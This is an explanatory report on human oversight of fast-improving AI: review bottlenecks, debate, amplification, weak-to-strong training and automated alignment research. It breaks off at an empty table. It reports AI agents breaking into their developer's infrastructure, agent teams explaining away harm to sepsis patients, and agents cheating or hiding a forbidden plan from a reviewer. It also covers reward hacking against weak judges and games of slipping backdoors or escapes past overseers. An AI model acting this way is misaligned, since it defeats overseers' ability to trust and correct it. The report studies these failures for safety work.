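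However, a safety margin measured in capability lasts less time as progress speeds up. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold margin in effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, that margin would last a little over nine months. At twice the pace it would last less than five months, and at ten times the pace, four weeks. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it didn't think the science of testing could show how large the margin should be. A margin measured in months would shrink less, but to set one, a company has to forecast how much its own progress will speed up.

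Outside assessors can reduce the problem of companies judging themselves if they have enough access. Without METR, the public wouldn't know that Anthropic's private figures came to 1.97. Earlier arrangements were weaker. The *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on the company's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's policy now requires full external reviews to be done by people with no financial interest in the company, and lets them publish their disagreements and judge its redactions. But Anthropic still chooses the reviewers, with the approval of the trust that helps oversee it.

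Toby Ord's proposal that developers report their generation times would give outsiders a quicker signal. If a company published the date on which most of its employees could first use each new model, anyone could see whether the intervals were getting shorter, without waiting for a public release or agreeing on an index of capability. A company could make the intervals look shorter or longer by changing what it counts as a generation, so it would also have to report how much each model had improved. These figures would measure only how fast AI was improving, and a company could lose the ability to correct its systems whether progress was fast or slow.

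## Why is it hard to keep humans in the loop as AI speeds up?

As AI gets faster, people become the slowest part of AI research, so developers have a growing reason to leave them out of it. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people must stay in control of AI that improves AI, and Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Oversight can still fail while people are formally in charge, if they lack the time or knowledge to check what they approve.

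### Who checks what in late 2026

A human is in the loop if a step can't go ahead until a person approves it. A human on the loop watches the work and can intervene, but the work continues unless they do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and OpenAI's September account of its research show how far each arrangement now applies in one cycle of AI development:

| Step | What AI does | What people do |
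|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Proposes some experiments | Approve: they set priorities and choose which ideas to pursue |
| Code | Writes over 80% of the code Anthropic adopts, and checks each change for faults | Direct the work and review code, but can't keep up |
| Experiments | Runs them and fixes many technical problems | Mostly watch, and correct agents that go wrong |
| Training | Monitors a growing share of the runs | Approve: they decide whether to scale up or pause |
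| Evaluation | Marks much of the work, including that of other agents | Decide which results to trust |
| Release | No final say | Approve |

According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction, under human supervision. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

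People can also still stop the process. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research infrastructure in July, it shut down a service it used for training, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. This is good evidence that the company's final check works, though it was used only after the harm had occurred.

### The price of a day's review

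Suppose one cycle of a company's work takes ten days, including one day for people to review it. Skipping the review would make the company only 11% faster. If AI then does the other nine days' work 30 times as fast, that work takes 0.3 days and the whole cycle takes 1.3. Review now takes up 77% of the cycle, and skipping it would make the company more than four times as fast. If AI speeds up the other work by a factor of s, skipping the review multiplies the company's speed by 1 + s/9.

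| Speed-up of the other work | Length of the cycle | Share spent on review | Further gain from removing the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 3 times | 4 days | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 1.9 days | 53% | 2.1 times |
| 30 times | 1.3 days | 77% | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.09 days | 92% | 12 times |

The review takes as long as before and is just as useful, but a company now gives up far more progress to do it. At a 30-fold speed-up, a company that does the review completes 23 cycles in a month, while a rival that skips it completes 100. Genewein and colleagues expect similar pressure across the economy, because tasks that still need people become bottlenecks that companies try harder to automate.

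A company might accept the delay if reviews prevented expensive mistakes. Suppose reviews catch one serious fault every 20 cycles. Skipping them saves 20 days over those cycles, so the company saves time overall if it can repair the fault in less than 20 days. But this calculation leaves out harm to everyone else and faults that nobody can repair. A company that considers only its own schedule will drop some reviews that the public would want it to keep.

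The company can also get most of the extra speed without abolishing review. If people check only one cycle in ten, the average cycle takes 0.4 days, which is more than three times as fast as checking every cycle. Or the company could start the next cycle while people review the last one. By the time the review was finished, it would have run about three more cycles based on work that nobody had approved.

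The arithmetic overstates the pressure in one respect, because a company can use its chips for other work during a delay. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after finding signs of dangerous cyber abilities. The following week, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A large company therefore loses much less by holding back one project than by holding back all its research.

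### Time, volume and understanding

A person on the loop, who monitors an AI without approving each action, has to notice a harmful action in time to stop it. If an agent works 30 times as fast as a person, a supervisor who spends an hour in a meeting comes back to work that would have taken a person 30 hours. If an action is irreversible, someone has to approve it beforehand, which brings back the delay of waiting for a human.

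Even if agents worked at human speed, they would produce too much for people to read. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who has an average share of that work and spends two hours a day checking it has less than five minutes for each hour of agent work.

Anthropic has responded by adding an AI reviewer, which it estimates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful. But it would have missed the other two-thirds, and because the test included only bugs that people had missed, the test doesn't measure how many bugs people catch that the AI would miss.

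More reviewers would not help if none of them understood the work. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that together cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The drop in errors is easy to confirm, but checking the fixes for side effects would require understanding years' worth of changes to unfamiliar code. Researchers are working on ways for people to judge work beyond their own abilities, with mixed results so far.

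People may also understand less of their own projects once AI does most of the work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One team at OpenAI has stopped holding help sessions because so few researchers now bring their technical problems to colleagues. AI agents are probably better at fixing those problems, but the sessions also helped people find out what others were doing.

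### Approval as a formality

People often accept automated advice they could have recognised as wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate instruments, and some also had a computer that alerted them to problems. When the computer failed to report a problem, students with the computer responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments.

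Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

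Code is easier to check than a scan because a reviewer can run it, but a reviewer who has approved a hundred good changes in a row has little reason to run the next one. Anthropic reports that over the past year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often. It sees this as a sign that Claude has improved, which is probably right, since Claude has improved on other measures too. But corrections would also become rarer if people had stopped looking closely.

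A company could test how attentive its reviewers are by planting faults in some of the changes they review and counting how many they catch. Airports test their security staff similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well people and systems oversee AI agents. The share of planted faults caught would be a useful addition because it measures reviewers' attention directly.

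### When agents check one another

An obvious remedy for a shortage of human reviewers is to have AI agents review one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes teams of agents as safe as a single agent. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

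Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and staying within the budget meant treating 14 people at most. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between staying within the budget and saving more lives.

Teams of nine AI agents, one manager and eight programmers, made less safe choices than a single agent running on the same model. On a sepsis detection task, the gap was largest for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. Its teams' programs caught about 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team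 on another task.

Much of the problem was that responsibility was spread among the agents. The manager gave each programmer one part of the program, and the teams were less likely than a single agent to test the whole. When they discovered that the program would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovering and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker on the news task.

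Having the agents review one another did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety also failed to close the gap. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable method combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

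Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Their safety lead was also an AI, so their remedy is a way of organising agents rather than a substitute for human oversight. Still, their results are a good reason not to count ten AI reviewers as ten independent checks. Adding a person at the end may not solve the problem if that person assumes the AI reviewers have already checked the work.

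### Authority without influence

People could also lose control slowly, without a dramatic failure of oversight. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and all of these people can refuse to cooperate. If AI did most of this work, people might keep their votes and legal rights but lose much of their bargaining power.

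This could happen without any AI rebelling, if each institution found that it did better by relying on AI and fell behind competitors when it didn't. The changes could also reinforce one another, for instance if companies that grew rich from AI used their wealth to influence the laws on it.

The same thing could happen inside an AI company. Suppose its board approves each new model based on tests that AI designed, ran and summarised. The board can legally refuse, but if the company no longer employs anyone who could do the tests independently, the board has few grounds to do so.

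One objection to this argument is that people already control others who know more than they do, as when shareholders dismiss a chief executive. But shareholders can turn to auditors and rival managers who understand the business, and in this scenario the auditors and managers would be AI systems too. Retired people are a better counterexample, because they keep a lot of political influence without working. But they live in societies where other people still work, and no one has seen a democracy in which almost nobody works.

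A more hopeful objection is that if AI systems faithfully did what people asked, people could use them to notice their loss of influence and organise against it. This seems plausible within one country but would be harder between rival countries, because a country that insisted on slow human decisions might lose ground to one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues describe a believable mechanism, but nobody yet has a good way to estimate how likely it is or how long it would take.

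### What only people can decide

Some people expect human judgement to become more valuable as AI makes other work cheap, because only people can say which results they want. Anthropic says its staff are still better than Claude at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.

Part of this advantage is shrinking. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% for the best model of April 2026. This sample favours the AI, because it includes only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher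 had chosen well, the copy of Claude preferred the AI's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

AI may well become better than people at choosing promising experiments, which is a technical skill. Deciding how many missed cases of sepsis a hospital should accept to save money is a value judgement. A more intelligent system could predict the consequences of each choice more accurately, but its predictions would not determine how the hospital should weigh lives against money.

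People may not be asked to make this judgement. In the sepsis experiment, the instructions contained two incompatible goals, and the agents settled the conflict themselves. A person could have said within a few minutes which goal mattered more, a much shorter delay than a day of review in every cycle. People might therefore keep control of such choices even if they stopped checking most of the code. But the agents would have to report each conflict honestly before resolving it.

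## How can people check work they could not do themselves?

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 works. If all of a superintelligent system's work were like this, people could check it without being nearly as capable as the system. Much of it would be harder to check, and researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that would let people judge it anyway.

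*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) draws an analogy with two classes of problems in computer science: P, which a computer can solve quickly, and NP, whose solutions it can check quickly. People can show a robot how to pick up a block, so the robot can learn by imitation. They can't show it how to do a backflip, but they can recognise a good one. A novice can't check the best move in a game of Go this way, because they can't tell that it is the best even when they see it.

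### A proof that nobody has read

Mathematicians can accept a proof they haven't read if it has been checked in Lean, which breaks an argument into steps so small that each follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. A small program called a kernel checks every step, so nobody needs to trust an AI that helped write the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files of the proof, and that a separately written checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Separate checkers matter because Lean's own kernel has had the kind of bug that could let a false proof through. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided standard set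 theory is sound.

People still have to check what the proof proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is above 2, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would soon be noticed. Stating something easier than intended is more dangerous, because the proof can then pass Lean's check. Of the 290 or so results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

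Checking that the right statement had been proved was easy for the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and two independent tools confirmed that the new proof proved exactly that statement. The check is harder for the classification of finite simple groups, which another AI system has proved in Lean. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

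In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that believing a theorem because Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. That is true, but anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check, which isn't possible with most appeals to authority.

This kind of checking used to take too much work for most mathematics. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI can therefore do much of the work of making its own mathematics checkable.

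Outside mathematics and some kinds of programming, such a program usually has nothing to check. Suppose an AI advises a government to build a tunnel instead of a bridge. A program could check the sums in the cost estimate, but not whether the traffic forecast for 2045 is sensible, whether the AI left out a relevant risk, or how much a spoilt view should count against a shorter journey. The advice has no exact statement that people could vet in advance, and there are no fixed rules for which steps from evidence to conclusion are allowed. The same is true of most research, including research on how to make AI safe.

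### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed setting two AI systems against each other on questions like these. Both see the question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things, and developers train both systems to win. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Say Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are really six. The judge can't count primes but can add, and can test a single number. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. Since the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on:

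| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

Alice is now claiming that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. For a range of a billion numbers, 30 splits would be enough. The judge sees only the one path through the argument where the two sides disagree. In theory, with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in the class PSPACE this way, and computer scientists believe that class is much larger than NP.

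The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels and could name the digit 59.4% of the time. OpenAI reports that when two agents that could see the whole picture argued for different digits by choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

Those agents knew something the judge didn't, and for years this seemed necessary for success. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that in experiments with language models, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but brought little benefit when everyone had the same information.

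The best test with human judges is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Across five experiments, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the risks of mirror-image bacteria. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers. They had no text hidden from the judges, but they knew far more about the subjects. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, accuracy didn't improve.

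This is a real gain, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Pooling several judges' votes, with some weighted more than others, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also suggest that what people learned carried over to related questions, but the improvement on those questions was too small to distinguish from chance.

Debate also has a weakness in theory, because a debater may know that a conclusion is suspect without being able to find the error. Bob could always find the wrong half because he could count primes himself. But if an argument has, say, 100 parts and one is wrong, neither debater may be able to work out which. Under the rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Bob instead gives each part a probability of being right. If he gives each part 99%, and the errors are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of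 being right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers newer rules with a stronger kind of guarantee, under which a debater's best strategy doesn't depend on what the opponent does. These proofs assume idealised debaters and judges, so experiments are still needed to show how well the rules work with real ones.

Debate is meant mainly as a way to train AI, but until 2026 there was little evidence that it worked for that. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, not for training. When the judge marked each solution unaided, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. When a second copy of the model criticised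 each solution first, the judge stayed about as reliable as before.

At its best, the model trained by debate got 74.7% of the problems right, compared with 72.6% for one trained without a critic and 77.3% for one trained on the correct answers. The gain of about two percentage points from debate is small. It matters more that the debate-trained model's accuracy didn't collapse later in training, because without an answer key nobody could tell when to stop.

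The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, whether or not the solution was right. But the limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained without such restrictions will probably learn to fool the judge.

### Splitting the task

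Another way to judge a large task is to judge its parts. In iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a person splits a task into parts that AI assistants can already do, checks the parts and combines them. Developers then train the assistant to produce the combined result in a single step. The person uses the improved assistant on a larger task, and the cycle repeats.

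Suppose a person needs a summary of a 500-page book that they have no time to read. Assistants summarise each of its 100 five-page passages in half a page, and the person checks these summaries against the passages. The assistants then combine each group of ten summaries into one, and combine the ten results into a summary of the book. The person makes 111 checks in total, none of which requires reading much more than five pages. An assistant trained on examples like this can summarise a whole book directly, and the person can move on to a shelf of ten books.

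If each check has a 1% chance of letting a mistake through, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the 111 checks will. The final summary can be wrong even when every check succeeds. In a detective novel, the summary of an early passage might reasonably leave out that the gardener is left-handed, and the final summary might then fail to explain how the detective solved the case. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty in AI agents that delegate to copies of themselves, where rewarding the agents for solving the parts doesn't show whether they chose the right parts.

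The 2018 experiments used algorithmic puzzles. In 2021 OpenAI used the splitting to summarise whole books, but a person with enough time can read a book and judge its summary, so this was still far from work that people cannot judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* lists iterated amplification among the methods that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks by late 2025. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests splitting "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear right answer and are where people most need help. But according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), which tasks can be split usefully is still an open question. Iterated amplification has a plausible design but much less evidence behind it than debate.

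### A weaker teacher

Debate and amplification are both meant to improve the judge, while weak-to-strong generalisation uses a poor judge and relies on the stronger model learning what the judge meant instead of copying the judge's mistakes.

Suppose a weak supervisor marks 1,000 solutions to arithmetic problems and gets 100 of the marks wrong at random. The rule "approve correct solutions" fits 900 of the marks, and no simple rule fits the rest, so a strong model that already understands arithmetic may learn to mark better than the supervisor. But if the supervisor made its 100 mistakes by approving every long solution, the rule "approve solutions that are correct or long" fits all 1,000 marks, and the strong model may learn to make the same mistakes.

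Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability is recovered when the strong model learns from the supervisor. For example, if the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model scores 80% when trained on correct answers, the gap is 20 points. A strong model that scores 75% when trained on the supervisor's answers has recovered 15 of those points, or 0.75 of the gap. In the first experiments, in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, the resulting model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far above its supervisor.

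In a newer experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters to teach one with four billion to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine AI agents, working on their own for five days, found a method that recovered 0.97. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved results by half a point, which was too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspects that this was because they adapted the method badly.

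The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see how well they had done, which was possible only because people knew the correct answers. If a superhuman system answered questions that no person could, nobody could give that feedback or calculate the recovered share. Human mistakes about such questions are also unlikely to be random. People tend to be persuaded by the same fluent but wrong explanations, so their errors are more like the supervisor's bias toward long solutions.

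### How large a gap can an overseer handle?

The experiments so far involve fairly small differences in ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight gets harder as the difference grows. They had AI models of different strengths play games in which one side tries to get past an overseer, and gave each model a chess-style Elo rating for each role. They then compared these ratings with a general rating based on people's votes on chatbots' answers. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of the time.

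From the fitted curves, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger than the first overseer:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
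| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The trends behind the figures are more informative. In debate, judges performed better as their general ability rose, but debaters did not, so stronger judges should help. In the code game, the attacker gained more from greater ability than the overseer did.

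The estimates already allow for oversight in several steps, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every step has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 800 points stronger than the first overseer, but the task favours overseers so much that they have a 400-point advantage against an opponent of equal ability. The formula in the paper then gives:

| Steps | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
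|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are individually safer, but more steps create more chances to fail, so four steps are better than eight. If the overseer has no built-in advantage, extra steps lower the chance of success. With a 400-point gap, the overseer has a 9% chance of succeeding in one step and 6% in two. It is therefore better to choose forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start, because adding steps can't make up for a task that favours the other side.

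Engels and colleagues also point out that the risk recurs with every new generation. If each generation brings a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven generations. That takes three and a half years if a generation lasts six months, but only seven months if it lasts one month. The same oversight method therefore carries more risk per year when progress is faster.

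The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because these are games from early 2025 in which researchers told the models to misbehave, and only the single-step results come from experiments. Later tests support the general pattern but give mixed evidence on the hopeful trend in debate. Kenton and colleagues found that a model learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner, though an extra round of debate made up for this. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's seemed to fall from 85.3% to 78.9%. The two models were about equally accurate beforehand, so a judge's ability alone doesn't determine whether debate will help it.

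### When the system optimises against the test

Genewein and colleagues call the broader difficulty the evaluation problem, and count it among the obstacles that could stall the step from AGI to superintelligence. Progress requires a measure of which systems are better, but strong optimisation tends to exploit gaps in that measure.

Even a very reliable evaluator can fail in this way. One that wrongly approves only one bad answer in 1,000 will almost certainly catch a single bad answer, but a system that searches through 10,000 bad answers for one that passes should find about ten. A more capable system can search more thoroughly, so the evaluator has to improve just to remain as useful as it was.

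Comparison with human answers also stops working above human level. While an AI is worse than the best doctors, graders can treat the doctors' diagnosis as correct. Once it is better, either the AI or the doctors could be wrong when they disagree. The graders could wait to see how the patients fare, but that is slow. Genewein and colleagues see a similar drawback in testing AI on open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where results are sparse and noisy. They also suggest having AI systems set problems for one another or compete directly. Competition can show which system is stronger, but not whether either is doing what people want.

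A more promising answer is that AI can help to monitor AI. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. Some exploited a flaw in the automatic checker, and the practice spread. Other agents, without being told to, called out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. The researchers who ran the simulation believe that it could have been contained if the objectors had been able to penalise cheats or call in a person. Srinivasan and colleagues similarly found that teams of agents behaved more safely when one member had the authority to fix problems.

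Monitors can also abandon a correct answer when others disagree. When Carro and colleagues put several copies of the same AI model on a panel, members in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than members in a wrong minority switched to the right one. The pattern reversed on panels of different models, which is a reason not to rely only on copies of a system to monitor it. But even with different models, no method of combining AI judges made the group significantly more accurate, however many judges there were.

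## Can each generation of AI be trusted to align the next?

If people can't check a superintelligence directly, they might still be able to align it (make it reliably try to do what people intend) in stages. They first align an AI about as capable as themselves, which helps them align a slightly stronger one, and so on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes copies of Agent N working with human researchers on the safety of Agent N+1 and estimating the probability that it is scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If the probability is low enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which joins the work on Agent N+2. People do less of the research at each stage. The plan requires a first agent that isn't scheming, and steps small enough for each agent to help align and evaluate its successor.

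### OpenAI's plan and what became of it

OpenAI adopted this strategy in July 2023, when its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike announced a "superalignment" team. They wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on a huge scale and use it to align superintelligence. They gave themselves four years, and OpenAI promised them a fifth of the computing power it had already secured. The team's best-known work was on weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model supervises a stronger one.

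In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company dissolved their team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". The team had not yet tested its plan, so the breakup is evidence about OpenAI's priorities, not about whether the plan can work.

Leike went on to do similar work at Anthropic, which now argues that automating alignment research matters more as AI begins to build itself, because safety research has to keep pace. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had the broader goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

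### The first results

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment of April 2026, nine Claude agents did far better than two human researchers, but their method didn't significantly improve a production model. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' 800 hours of work cost about $18,000. The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer.

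A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of language models, such as flattery, deception and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models for about half an hour at a time. The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

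Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, and the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

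One part of the study tested the whole strategy on a small scale. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the corrected model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

This is encouraging, but it was an easy case. The two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capability index, and the early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also used the audit to choose its best attempt, which tends to inflate the final score. Above all, people had already identified the ten faults and worked out how to measure them, whereas an AI that aligns its successor also has to find faults that nobody has a test for.

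Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight it disguised a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed it. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the monitoring might miss one that was.

### Plenty of labour, but work that is hard to grade

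The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a detailed case for automating alignment research in two 2025 essays, *AI for AI safety* and *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He argues that safety research has to keep up with AI that improves itself, and that human researchers may be too few and too slow to do this alone. AI researchers could be numerous, fast and cheap. They would only have to match the best human alignment researchers and be safe enough to employ, which wouldn't require superintelligence or values that anyone would trust with the future of the world.

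Carlsmith expects experiments to be easier to automate than conceptual work, such as predicting how a future system might fail in a way nobody has seen. People can judge experiments by the usual standards of science, and the results could help them judge the conceptual work. Anthropic suggests that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours, which would free people to work on vaguer problems.

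The same labour can make AI more capable, and capability research may gain more from it. A developer can quickly measure whether a new training method raises scores in mathematics, but nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would misbehave when it had a real chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as staged scenarios, and judge how much the results mean.

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could try hundreds of half-hour fixes, but some failures may appear only when a model works for days. Ord also thinks self-improvement would probably speed up work that creates risks more than work that reduces them. If capability research became ten times faster and alignment research three times faster, each new capability would arrive after less than a third as much alignment work as before.

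*Automated alignment is harder than you think* is mainly about a different danger, that AI agents will produce a convincing safety case that is wrong. This would be worse than the agents simply failing to find a way to align the next model, because people would know about that failure and could stop. Developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. AI also makes mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment an error might be discovered only when a dangerous system is released.

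A recent attempt to train AI auditors shows how hard auditing is to grade. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded an auditor for getting a model to behave in concerning ways, and then for finding a behaviour they had planted. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when some of the models were harmless, so that false alarms lowered the auditor's score. A small model trained this way matched a much stronger one. Better grading is therefore possible, at least when researchers have planted the flaw themselves and know the answer.

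### How errors accumulate

Suppose that each handover from one AI to the next preserves people's intent with probability 0.99, and that failures are independent and permanent. The chance that the intent survives twenty handovers is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. If the probability is 0.95, the chance falls to about 0.36. For the intent to have a 90% chance of surviving all twenty, each handover has to succeed about 99.5% of the time. Developers would need to observe hundreds of handovers to confirm a success rate that high, and there have been very few.

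The outlook is much better if people can repair a failure later. In the table below, each generation that has lost the intent has some chance of a successor that regains it:

| Chance that a handover preserves intent | No repair | 20% chance of repair per generation | 50% chance of repair per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
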